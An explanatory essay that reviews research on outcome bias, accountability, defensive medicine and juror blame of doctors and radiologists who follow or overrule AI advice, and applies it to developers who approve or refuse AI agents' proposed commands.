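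Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people rated the same decision as better made when it turned out well, even when they knew everything the decision maker had known at the time. The questionnaire kept cases with different results far apart so that people would not compare them. When Spranca and colleagues put good and bad results next to each other, only nine of the 57 students judged the behaviour more harshly because the harm had occurred. The two studies used different stories, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that few people would defend judging by results once they noticed they were doing it. A manager investigating a lost folder sees only one result, so has no second case to compare it with.

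The replication gave mixed results on this point. In the witness story, participants judged the witness 0.4 standard deviations more harshly if the innocent driver was fined. In the tennis story, the outcome made little difference to how immoral John seemed. Both stories are about people who intended harm, so they are a poor test of how we judge someone who took a reasonable risk.

Outcome bias can lead people to blame reviewers for good decisions. Suppose a developer approves 100 deletions, each with a 5% chance of being harmful. On average, five cause harm, for a total loss of 45, whereas refusing all 100 would have meant a loss of 95. Approving was the better choice every time, but the developer has five incidents to explain. Refusing would have left none, because a refused command has no outcome for anyone to judge. A manager could reduce this problem by asking someone to assess the decision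 before they learn how it turned out.

### When accountability improves judgment

Employers hold people accountable partly to make them more careful, and it often works. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* describes an experiment in which professional regulators and students judged a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability made the regulators take more time and recall the facts more accurately, and they were not swayed by whatever they had read last. Tetlock and Mellers cite other studies in which accountable people took evidence against their own view more seriously and gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. If the same applies to reviewers, some fear of blame could be useful.

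But accountability can also make judgment worse. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences how people decide, "but it's not always good". In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) gave people useful evidence mixed with irrelevant details and asked them to make predictions. The irrelevant details weakened people's predictions, especially when they were accountable. A reviewer who has to justify a decision might also give too much weight to padding in an agent's explanation.

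In their 1999 review of this research, Lerner and Tetlock therefore asked when accountability reduces a bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. This depends partly on whether people know what their audience thinks. Those who know tend to conform. Without that knowledge, people must find a decision they could defend to anyone, which usually takes more thorough and even-handed thinking. A manager who wants careful reviews should avoid announcing that agents are reckless, or that the team is too slow to trust them.

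More thought may not be enough. Accountable participants in the drug experiment thought in more complex ways but still avoided the decision. As Tetlock and Mellers point out, accountability that does not improve sensitivity can only change the mix of errors people make. This can be worthwhile if people had the wrong threshold, but an employer has to tell them which threshold it wants.

Defensive judgment also depends on what people have to answer for. An employer can judge them by their results (outcome accountability) or by how they reached the decision (process accountability). In the folder example, process accountability could mean asking whether the developer looked at the files and checked for a backup, whatever happened afterwards. Artinger and colleagues recommend that organisations reward good process, because no manager can fully control the outcome.

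Laboratory studies mostly support this. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which process accountability led people to search for information more thoroughly, give better-calibrated probabilities and waste less on failing projects. One proposed reason is that people worry less about how others will judge them when they use a procedure they can defend. If so, process accountability would reduce the fear behind defensive decisions.

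Patil and colleagues warn that these experiments may make process accountability look more effective than it is. Participants usually had to work out a sound procedure themselves because they did not know which ones the evaluators considered good. Employees generally know the accepted routine and can follow it even if it is bad. A reviewer who has to tick "checked for backup" can tick it without checking, then use the form to defend a careless decision. The form could also create a new imbalance if only approvals require a written reason, because refusing would then be less work. Requiring equally long reasons for approvals and refusals would avoid this.

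A much longer experiment also found a disadvantage to process accountability. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to process accountability, outcome accountability or a mixture. Participants gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean missile test, and all received the same training. The process group was scored on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and on how useful other forecasters found their reasoning. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, the outcome group's average forecasts had an error of 0.28, compared with 0.30 for the mixture and 0.33 for the process group. However, the process group shared knowledge more effectively, and their explanations helped other people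 make better forecasts. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one version of each system, so a better measure of process might have produced better results.

This seriously challenges the idea that process accountability always leads to better decisions. But the tournament's organisers eventually learned the answer to every question, whatever the forecaster had predicted. A reviewer's employer usually learns the outcomes of only the approved proposals, so a reviewer judged on known outcomes could get a perfect record by refusing everything. Outcome accountability would be fairer if the employer also ran a sample of the refused commands on a copy of the system to see which would have been harmless.

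## What defensive medicine shows about fear of liability

Defensive medicine is one of the most studied kinds of defensive judgment. Doctors practise it when they depart from sound care mainly because of the threat of a malpractice suit, a claim for compensation over negligent treatment. The idea emerged in the United States in the 1970s, as such claims became more common. According to the MPS Foundation, which funds research on patient safety, at least 1,000 journal articles have since discussed defensive medicine, but researchers still disagree about how common it is and even whether it exists.

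Fear of a lawsuit can lead doctors to do more or to do less. *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*, a 2005 press release from the medical journal JAMA carried by Newswise, summarises a survey in which David Studdert and colleagues call these responses "assurance" and "avoidance". Assurance means providing extra services of little or no medical value, such as tests and referrals, to prevent a bad outcome, discourage a claim or persuade a court that the care was adequate. Fuller notes can serve the same purpose. Avoidance means turning away complicated patients or giving up procedures that often go wrong, to reduce legal risk.

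Assurance and avoidance both have counterparts in the approval of AI actions. Suppose an agent asks to delete "old_results" and the developer already believes that this is safe enough. Under assurance, the developer would approve the command only after asking the agent for a file listing they don't need, getting a colleague to look and writing a paragraph of justification. Under avoidance, they would refuse the command or arrange never to be the person who reviews deletions. Assurance widens the range in which the reviewer asks for more information before deciding, as DeKay and Asch found for doctors' tests, and avoidance lowers the approval threshold.

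People who fear liability choose whichever option is easier to defend. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* (Yılmaz Başer, Başer and colleagues, 2026) cites a Turkish study of negligent homicide claims involving emergency departments, in which the most common allegation was that doctors had not examined the patient adequately. A scan helps a doctor answer that allegation, so fear of it leads to more scans. A surgeon considering a risky optional operation has an incentive to do less, because not operating avoids any accusation of botching it.

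Omission bias therefore does little to reduce the blame on a doctor who skips a scan. Patients expect doctors to investigate, whereas the tennis player had no comparable duty to mention the cayenne pepper. An employer who tells reviewers to check every command may create a similar duty, which would make a skipped check harder to defend than an unnecessary one.

### What doctors report

Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in May 2003, when malpractice insurance was unusually unstable. The survey covered six specialties in which lawsuits are common, including neurosurgery and obstetrics, and 824 doctors (65%) replied. Among them, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, and 92% reported assurance behaviour, such as ordering extra tests. In the previous three years, 42% had restricted their practice, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients who seemed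 likely to sue. Doctors reported more defensive practice if they lacked confidence in their insurance or found the premiums a burden.

These doctors had more reason than most to fear a lawsuit, but high figures are common elsewhere. Yılmaz Başer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Zheng and colleagues, which pooled surveys from around the world and estimated that 75.8% of doctors practise defensive medicine. *The occurrence, types, reasons, and mitigation strategies of defensive medicine among physicians*, a review of 27 studies, found rates ranging from 6.7% among Dutch neurosurgeons to 99.8% among Iranian general practitioners. Differences between legal systems probably don't explain all of that range, and the surveys did not all use the same question.

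Doctors may also practise defensive medicine only rarely, even when most of them report it. Ghozlan, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, surveyed 211 doctors, of whom 84.4% reported defensive acts. The doctors also rated how often they engaged in ten such behaviours, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"), and the average was only 2.1. The doctors themselves reported how often they acted defensively and judged which acts were unnecessary, and nobody checked patients' charts. The respondents were volunteers with an average age of 30, so they may not be typical of doctors in Jordan.

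Yılmaz Başer and colleagues surveyed 128 emergency specialists in Türkiye to see whether anxiety about malpractice was associated with assurance, avoidance or both. More anxious doctors reported more assurance (a correlation of 0.383), but the correlation with avoidance was weak and not statistically significant (0.139). The researchers suggest that emergency doctors have little opportunity for avoidance because they generally have to see whoever arrives. However, the assurance score included spending more time with patients and explaining procedures more fully, which are often good care, so some of the correlation may reflect useful caution.

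Avoidance is more common in some other places. In an Egyptian survey, *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings*, 80.0% of 340 hospital doctors said they had avoided high-risk patients and 79.7% said they had ordered unnecessary investigations. A reviewer of AI actions can usually refuse with a single key press, whereas extra checks take effort. Avoidance is much harder for an emergency doctor, so fear of blame could produce more avoidance relative to extra checks at the approval step than in an emergency department.

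Doctors also learn to fear lawsuits from what happens to their colleagues. Only 16.4% of the Turkish doctors had faced a malpractice suit themselves, but 78.1% knew a colleague who had. Of those who knew such a colleague, 83.0% had reconsidered at least one medical decision because of the risk of a lawsuit, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Doctors who had faced a suit themselves were less likely to have reconsidered a decision than those who had not, but there were only 21 of them. In Jordan, doctors who had faced a lawsuit practiced more defensive medicine.

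In *Defensive medicine and test ordering after colleague sued* (2019), Ly used records of decisions by 361 American doctors, rather than the doctors' own accounts, to examine how often they ordered CT and MRI scans after an injury report was filed against a colleague in the same practice. Claims involving a death accounted for more of the change in ordering than other claims did. Ly suggests that doctors may respond more to perceived risk than to objective risk. Similarly, one developer's reprimand over a lost database could make a whole team more cautious, even if the chance of another reprimand has not changed.

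### What doctors do when patients cannot sue

To find out how much the threat of a lawsuit changes treatment, researchers need similar patients who differ in whether they can sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found such patients in the US military's health system. Active-duty personnel could not sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their dependents could. Everyone could sue over care at a civilian hospital.

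| Patient | Military hospital | Civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Dependent or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

The first step compares active-duty patients at the two kinds of hospital. Any difference could be due to immunity from lawsuits, but military hospitals might also treat people less intensively in general. The second step makes the same comparison for dependents and retirees, who can sue in either place, so immunity cannot explain any difference in their care. Subtracting the second difference from the first estimates the effect of immunity. For example, if active-duty patients received 8% less care at military hospitals and the other patients received 3% less, immunity would account for the remaining 5 percentage points.

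The subtraction fails if the two groups choose their hospitals for different reasons, for example if sicker soldiers go to civilian hospitals but sicker dependents do not. Frakes and Gruber therefore also studied closures of military base hospitals, which pushed patients towards civilian care whether they wanted it or not. A closure moved some active-duty patients from a hospital where they could not sue to one where they could. Dependents could sue before and after the move, so they again served as the comparison group.

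NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from a US economic research organisation, reports that both approaches gave about the same answer. The study used 2003 to 2013 records of nearly 12 million people and focused on hospital inpatients. Immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient care by about 5%. Diagnostic testing fell by 22%, so most of the effect was on assurance. Patients who could not sue did not fare measurably worse, at least in deaths and readmissions.

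Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive", and the 5% is a rough estimate. In an online appendix, they repeated the analysis for conditions that need immediate care, where patients have less time to choose a hospital, and found a reduction of roughly 2% to 4%, depending on the method. When they included children and people over 60, the reduction was between about 4% and 13%.

According to Frakes and Gruber's appendix, a closure reduced active-duty patients' chance of being in a military hospital by 13 percentage points, and their treatment became 3% to 4% more intensive relative to that of other patients. If the whole increase came from the patients who moved, the effect on each of them must have been far larger than the main estimate of 5%. Either immunity has a larger effect than that estimate, or the closures also changed something else.

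The finding of no measurable harm also has limits. Fewer than one patient in 200 died within 90 days, so the study could have missed a small increase in deaths. Active-duty personnel are healthier than most people, so missing a test may have harmed them less. Military doctors are more likely than others to be salaried, so the effect might differ where doctors earn money from each test.

Military doctors are immune from lawsuits, but a successful claim may still harm them, mainly in their careers. ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency doctors, explained in 2009 that a central committee reviews each doctor's conduct after a settlement or judgment in a military case. If the committee finds negligence, the doctor's name goes into a national data bank, which can affect their future employment. An employee who approves an AI's bad command may be in a similar position, since the company would probably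 compensate the customer while the employee's reputation suffered.

Congress has since weakened the immunity the study relied on. Patrick Malone Law, a firm that represents patients, notes that legislation for 2020 gave active-duty personnel a limited right to claim compensation. The change came after the period Frakes and Gruber examined, so it does not affect their results.

### Why caps on damages do less

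Many proposals to reduce defensive medicine limit how much injured patients can win. Some US states cap damages for losses that have no market price, such as pain and suffering. *The Impact of State Tort Reforms on Imaging Utilization* compared states before and after such reforms, using data on doctors' office visits from 1999 to 2010. Permanent caps reduced the probability that a primary care doctor ordered an X-ray or similar scan by 1.0%. Rules that let defendants pay in instalments reduced it by 1.6%.

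*Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* notes that most research has used state reforms as a stand-in for doctors' legal risk, with inconsistent results. One reason may be that caps on damages don't affect most claims. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Beyond the Hearsay*, a study of 40,916 doctors found that 7.4% faced a claim in a given year, but only 1.6% faced one that led to a payment. A cap can reduce the largest payments, but a doctor can still face an investigation and damage to their reputation.

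Doctors' fears do not closely follow the law. Insurance Journal (2013) reports a study by Emily Carrier and colleagues in which patients with headaches were more likely to have a brain scan if their doctor worried a lot about malpractice. The researchers found no consistent relationship when they used objective measures of each state's legal risk, such as caps on damages. Carrier concluded that traditional reforms "don't appear to resolve the concerns" behind defensive medicine. The Indian loan officers whom Banerjee and colleagues studied were similarly unmoved by official guidance meant to reassure them.

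Malpractice claims in a doctor's area may influence the doctor more than legislation does. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that emergency departments in areas where malpractice claims were more common admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain. Local doctors may hear about the claims and become more cautious. But areas with many claims may also differ in other ways, such as how many hospital beds they have or what patients expect.

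Caps may do more to reduce avoidance. A study by Daniel Kessler and colleagues, described in the same JAMA press release as the Pennsylvania survey, tracked the number of doctors practising in each state from 1985 to 2001. Three years after a state adopted reforms that directly reduced awards, it had 3.3% more doctors than it otherwise would have. Much of the increase came from changes in how many doctors started practising or retired, and less from moves between states. A company that punishes its reviewers harshly may likewise struggle to find people willing to do the job, and the approval rate of those who remain would not reveal the shortage.

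### Near-universal reports and a modest measured effect

In some surveys, more than 90% of doctors admit to practising defensive medicine, yet immunity from liability reduced inpatient care by only about 5%. The surveys count doctors who ever practise defensively, so a doctor who orders one unnecessary scan a year counts as much as one who orders them daily, while the 5% measures the change in the amount of care. If 93% of doctors each ordered an unnecessary scan for one patient in 20, fewer than 5% of patients would have one.

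Estimates based on individual decisions fall between the two. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* cites a study that judged 28% of doctors' orders and 13% of costs to be at least partly defensive. *Defensive Medicine*, a clinical review with the same main title as Frakes and Gruber's paper, reports that 2.9% of inpatient costs were purely defensive and another 10.1% somewhat defensive. Many decisions evidently have several motives, and removing the fear of a lawsuit would save nothing if the doctor would have ordered the same test anyway. The review also cites a national estimate that defensive medicine made up 2.8% of US health costs in 2008, or $55 billion, though this involved many assumptions.

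Surveys may exaggerate the problem. Doctors who resent malpractice law have a reason to blame it for their unnecessary tests, and are probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. But the military study may underestimate the problem. Doctors who treat both soldiers and their families may use the same routines for everyone, which would shrink the difference between the two groups. The two forms of defensive medicine also change total spending in opposite directions. If fear added 8% to hospital bills through extra tests and removed 3% by discouraging risky operations, researchers would see only the net increase of 5%.

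Some unnecessary tests have little to do with fear. *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* (Müller, Hansen and Renzelmann, 2025) points out that some health systems pay doctors for extra diagnostic work even when its value is unproven. A doctor who earns money from a test and feels safer after ordering it may not know which motive mattered more. Payment cannot easily explain the military result, because the subtraction removes any effect that was the same for both groups of patients. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* also cites evidence that legal pressure leads doctors to provide more services under any payment system.

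Patients may also ask for tests. Such a test is defensive if the doctor considers it harmful and agrees only to prevent a complaint, but not if the doctor agrees because the patient would value the reassurance. The order would look the same in the records either way. The military comparison accounts for patients' wishes only if the difference between what soldiers and dependents asked for was the same at both kinds of hospital.

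Habit is harder to separate from fear, because fear can create the habit. *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine* surveyed US neurosurgeons, and 72% said they ordered imaging solely for defensive purposes. The researchers argue that such tests gradually become standard practice. Spinal scans for back pain, for example, are becoming part of the initial examination, where doctors may once have relied on the patient's history and a physical examination. Once most doctors order the scan, one who doesn't is harder to defend. New doctors may then learn it as normal care without thinking about lawsuits, so removing the legal threat would have little immediate effect.

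A team that reviews AI actions could develop the same kind of habit. After a serious incident, it might require a second person to approve every deletion. Two years later, reviewers would be following the rule because it was standard procedure, and asking them whether they feared blame would not reveal why the team adopted it.

### Does liability prevent carelessness?

The case for liability is that people take more care when they must answer for negligence. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine 'Work'?* describes research by Anupam Jena and colleagues that might seem to support this. In six of seven specialties, doctors who spent more faced fewer malpractice claims, even after adjusting for differences between patients. The fifth of internal medicine doctors who spent least, about $19,000 per hospital admission, had a 1.5% chance of an alleged malpractice incident the following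 year, compared with 0.3% for the fifth who spent most, about $39,000. Obstetricians who performed more caesareans also faced fewer claims.

The extra care may have prevented injuries, in which case much of it was not wasteful. Or patients may be less likely to sue a doctor who has visibly tried everything, even if the extra tests did them no good. High-spending doctors may also differ in some other way, such as spending more time with patients. The study does not show which explanation is right, but it suggests that assurance may protect doctors, which would give them a reason to continue it whether or not patients benefit.

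The military study tests more directly whether liability prevents harm. Outcomes did not measurably worsen when patients lost the right to sue, which is evidence against a large protective effect. But the doctors still answered to superiors, colleagues and professional standards, and may have been careful for their patients' sake anyway. The result therefore supports removing one source of blame from people who remain accountable in other ways much more strongly than it supports removing accountability altogether.

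The risk of a claim also seems to depend too weakly on negligence for liability to encourage care efficiently. In an editorial summarised in the JAMA press release, Peter Budetti argued that the legal system fails to compensate most avoidable injuries from medical errors. Careless doctors may therefore never face a claim, while careful ones may face several, since nearly four in five of the claims in the study of 40,916 doctors ended without payment.

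### What carries over to reviewers of AI proposals

The medical evidence makes it plausible that fear of blame will change reviewers' decisions and often lead to extra checking, but it cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect. A 5% reduction in hospital care does not correspond to any particular change in an approval rate, and reviewers' working conditions differ from doctors' in several ways that affect both how much they fear blame and what they can do about it.

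Most reviewers have less reason to fear a lawsuit than doctors do. A customer whose data an agent destroys is more likely to sue the company than the employee who approved the action, and a developer working on their own files has nobody to answer to. Among the Turkish emergency doctors, 95.1% worried about paying compensation and 43.9% about losing the respect of family and colleagues. The second worry is likely to be more relevant to an employee, and it may still be enough to make them decide defensively, as it was for many of the German managers whom Artinger and colleagues surveyed. Doctors who use AI advice face both worries, and they also have to consider how jurors would judge them for following or ignoring it.

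The number of decisions is also very different. A developer who answers 40 prompts a day makes about 10,000 decisions in a working year. If a reprimand comes once every few years, the risk per prompt is tiny, and most people would stop thinking about it. But if they do respond with assurance, spending two extra minutes on every prompt would take more than 330 hours a year. Reviewers can't keep that up for long, so they may start refusing quickly and defensively or, if the team objects to delays, checking only superficially before they approve.

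Finally, reviewers often don't find out whether their caution was justified. An unnecessary scan still produces a result, and a hospital can record whether a patient died or was readmitted however many tests they had, so Frakes and Gruber could check whether less testing harmed patients. To repeat their test with rejected commands, an employer would need to run trials on a copy of the system, or randomly vary which reviewers were liable and measure the losses on both sides.

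Such a test would matter because immunity could help or harm, depending on what else reviewers fear. In the folder example, a reviewer who expects a blame of 10 for wrongful approvals and none for wrongful rejections has a threshold of 5%, and immunity would restore it to the correct 10%. If the reviewer also expects a blame of 1 for holding up the work with a wrongful rejection, the threshold is about 9.5%, which is already close to correct. Immunity that covered only approvals would then raise it to 18%, because the reviewer would still expect blame for wrongful rejections.

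Immunity could also make reviewers less likely to look in the folder. The extra tests that military doctors skipped may have been of little value to young, healthy patients, but looking at the files is often the only way to tell a harmless deletion from a disastrous one. An employer could preserve the incentive to look by giving reviewers immunity for outcomes while still holding them accountable for doing basic checks. It could also compensate the owner of any lost files itself, so that the owner doesn't bear the loss when the reviewer is protected.

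## Whom people blame when a human accepts or rejects AI advice

A patient can sue a doctor for following an AI's advice or for ignoring it. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) predicted how existing law would treat such cases, of which US courts had decided almost none. According to Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they analysed eight scenarios and concluded that doctors would face liability only if they injured a patient by departing from standard care, the treatment competent doctors would normally give. Doctors would therefore be legally safest using a medical AI as a "confirmatory tool" for what they already planned to do. If the AI recommended an unusually high dose, the doctor would have a legal reason to refuse it, even if the higher dose was better for the patient.

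Cover is the protection from blame that people get by following a recommendation, rule or common practice. Price and colleagues expected doctors to get cover from following common practice but not from following an AI's recommendation. If people judge reviewers the same way, a developer who approves an agent's unusual action will get the full blame when it goes wrong. But in the United States, jurors often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably, and researchers can ask potential jurors how they would judge.

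### Jurors and the chemotherapy dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, ran an experiment in March 2020 with about 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer, at a hospital that routinely used an AI to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in all four versions, so the outcome cannot explain any difference in how people judged the doctor. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

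In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the judge, whereas a US jury has to choose between experts hired by each side.

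| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

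(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

The last two rows show the options for a doctor who receives unusual advice. In 2020, participants thought it more reasonable to accept the advice (5.09) than to reject it and give the standard dose (4.55), the opposite of what Price and colleagues predicted. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the gap between the ratings for accepting and rejecting was much larger, at 1.90 points, because a doctor who rejected that advice went against both the AI and common practice.

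In the 2020 experiment, following the AI raised doctors' scores more than giving the standard dose did. Doctors who followed the AI scored 1.22 points higher than doctors who overruled it to give the same dose, whether that dose was standard or nonstandard. Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points, whatever the AI had recommended. When the AI and common practice conflicted, the ratings formed a single cluster. They would have formed two if participants had simply been split between people who cared about the AI and people who cared about common practice.

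US adults showed the same pattern in 2023, but the differences were much smaller. The gap for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 to 0.71 points. The gap for rejecting nonstandard advice fell from 0.54 to 0.13 and was no longer statistically significant. Tacconelli and colleagues take the repeated pattern as evidence that these judgments are stable over time, but the amount of protection from blame evidently changed. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as medical AI became more common, but it appears to have weakened. People may have become less impressed by AI. The two samples may also have differed, since the researchers excluded about a third of those who finished the 2020 survey and nearly half of the US participants in 2023.

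German adults came closest to the original prediction. They gave more weight to standard care than to the AI's advice, and rated rejecting nonstandard advice slightly higher than accepting it, though that difference could easily be due to chance. German physicians were generally more lenient towards the doctor, and rated accepting nonstandard advice as highly as accepting standard advice. But only about 60 physicians, all from academic hospitals, rated each version of the story, so their ratings are rough estimates.

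In these stories, a doctor who accepts the AI's advice is like a reviewer who approves an AI's action. When wrongly accepting the advice and wrongly rejecting it did the same harm, people usually blamed the doctor at least as much for rejecting it. This suggests that blame would push reviewers towards approval. However, no story had a doctor who decided without an AI, so the experiments cannot show whether following the AI reduced blame or overruling it increased blame.

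### The radiologist who missed a brain bleed

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked participants to read about a lawsuit against a radiologist and decide whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, the radiologist had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682 participants). In one version there was no AI. In the others, an AI had either caught the problem or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

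| Version of the story | Held radiologist liable: brain bleed | Held radiologist liable: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it, error rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, overruling a correct AI raised the share of people who found the radiologist liable from 56.3% to 72.9%. Agreeing with a mistaken AI helped the radiologist little, if at all. The drop from 56.3% to 50.0% was not statistically significant, and the drop in the cancer case was even smaller.

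This partly supports McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which people suffer an extra loss if they go against a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess also assume that following the recommendation gives complete protection, but half the participants still held the radiologist liable when the AI had missed the bleed too.

The penalty for overruling the AI makes radiologists more cautious here, because the AI was giving a warning. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird argues that the penalty for disagreeing with an AI is so high that radiologists have an incentive not to. Patients then undergo follow-up scans and the resulting anxiety, and everyone pays more for healthcare. This is another form of defensive medicine, though the experiment measured only jurors' opinions, not how many scans radiologists ordered.

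A developer is in the radiologist's position when a security tool flags a command as dangerous, and in the opposite position when the only advice is the agent's own request to run it.

### Two remedies and what they cost

Disclosing the AI's error rate reduced the blame for overruling it. Telling participants that half of the scans the AI flagged were false alarms reduced the share who held the radiologist liable for missing the bleed from 72.9% to 48.8%. In the cancer case, the share fell only from 78.7% to 73.1%. Disclosure also reduced blame when the radiologist had agreed with the AI. When participants learned that only 1% of the scans the AI cleared contained an abnormality, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 50.0% to 34.0%.

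In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and that once they learn it makes mistakes, they have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. Participants may instead have reasoned from the error rates, since it is reasonable to doubt an AI whose alarms are false half the time and to trust one that misses very little. If so, disclosing the error rates could harm a radiologist who overruled a better AI, one whose alarms were false only 5% of the time. The researchers tested only one value of each error rate, so we can't tell which explanation is correct.

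Disclosure also did not remove the pressure to agree with the AI. When participants did not see error rates, they held the radiologist liable for the bleed 22.9 percentage points more often for overruling the AI than for agreeing with it. When they saw error rates, the gap was 14.8 points. In the cancer case, the gap rose from 15.2 to 16.7 points with disclosure. About 130 people read each version, so these changes could be due to chance. Disclosure seems to reduce overall blame more effectively than it narrows the gap.

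Somebody also has to measure the error rates. Hospitals can do this with follow-up tests on patients whose scans the AI flagged. To learn how often a security tool raises false alarms about an agent's commands, an employer would have to find out what the blocked commands would have done. A rate measured on another company's systems might be badly wrong for the employer's own.

The other remedy is to change how the radiologist works. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues gave 282 participants a similar story, in which the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had caught. In one version, the radiologist interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist interpreted it twice, first without the AI and then with it. The share of participants who held the radiologist liable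 was 74.7% after a single reading and 52.9% after two. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* notes that the second figure is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment for a radiologist who used no AI.

The second reading did not help the patient in the story, because the radiologist made the same mistake twice, but it may have helped the radiologist by showing that they had used their own judgment. The researchers acknowledge that the benefit may come from giving an opinion before seeing the AI's, rather than from reading the scan twice. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem too.

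Reading every scan twice takes time that radiologists could spend on other patients. It could also make their decisions worse, because people who have taken a position tend to defend it, as Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger argued. A radiologist who has written "no bleed" may be slower to accept that the AI is right. But someone who forms an opinion first is also less likely to copy the AI without thinking. Which effect is larger matters more to patients than what jurors think of the procedure.

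A developer cannot easily judge a command before the agent proposes it, but before the agent starts work, they could list the folders that must be kept. A list without "old_results" would show that the developer had thought about the risk, and it would add no work to each prompt. The developer would look worse, however, if they had listed the folder and then approved its deletion.

### Blame for a person who could have stepped in

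In the medical stories, the doctor made the final decision, but people also blame humans who were only supervising a machine. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, a grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide. *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (Avery, 2022) tested how potential jurors assign fault when a machine hands control to a person and harm follows. One experiment was about a car accident and the other about a bail decision made with a racially biased algorithm.

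When a machine handed over to a person, participants put most of the fault on the person, even when the handover left them little chance of performing well, and less on the machine, its developers or the company responsible for it. Avery calls this "fumble bias". When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally. Avery found that people assigned more fault to whoever they thought more capable of moral responsibility. Teaching participants how difficult such handovers are partly corrected the bias.

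People may be blamed more for an AI's mistake if they could have taken control, even if they never did. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, studied systems that let a person take over. Dinerstein (2024), in *The Illusion of Control*, describes an experiment in which 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two drivers. Half read that the car could only drive itself, and the rest read that the owner could have driven it manually but had chosen not to. The second group condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable. The researchers found the same pattern in stories about a surgical robot, an AI that read X-rays and a program that picked stocks.

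Another 454 participants, this time Americans, read about a car that injured a child. They blamed the human more when the car had a manual mode, even when the AI was less likely than people to make mistakes. They also saw the human as more of a cause of the accident and found it easier to imagine how the human could have prevented it. According to Arnestad and colleagues, people hold the human more responsible even when that person had no time or ability to take control.

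The two sets of experiments differ on who gets most of the blame. In the Norwegian experiment, participants still held the car's manufacturer more liable than its owner, while Avery's participants put most of the fault on the human operator. This may be because Avery's operators had been given control before the harm occurred, whereas the Norwegian car was still driving itself. An approval prompt is closer to Avery's handover, since the agent stops and waits for a person to decide. But the AI's developer may still share the blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed the human more than the AI for the same action, but blamed the user less when they also considered the AI's developer.

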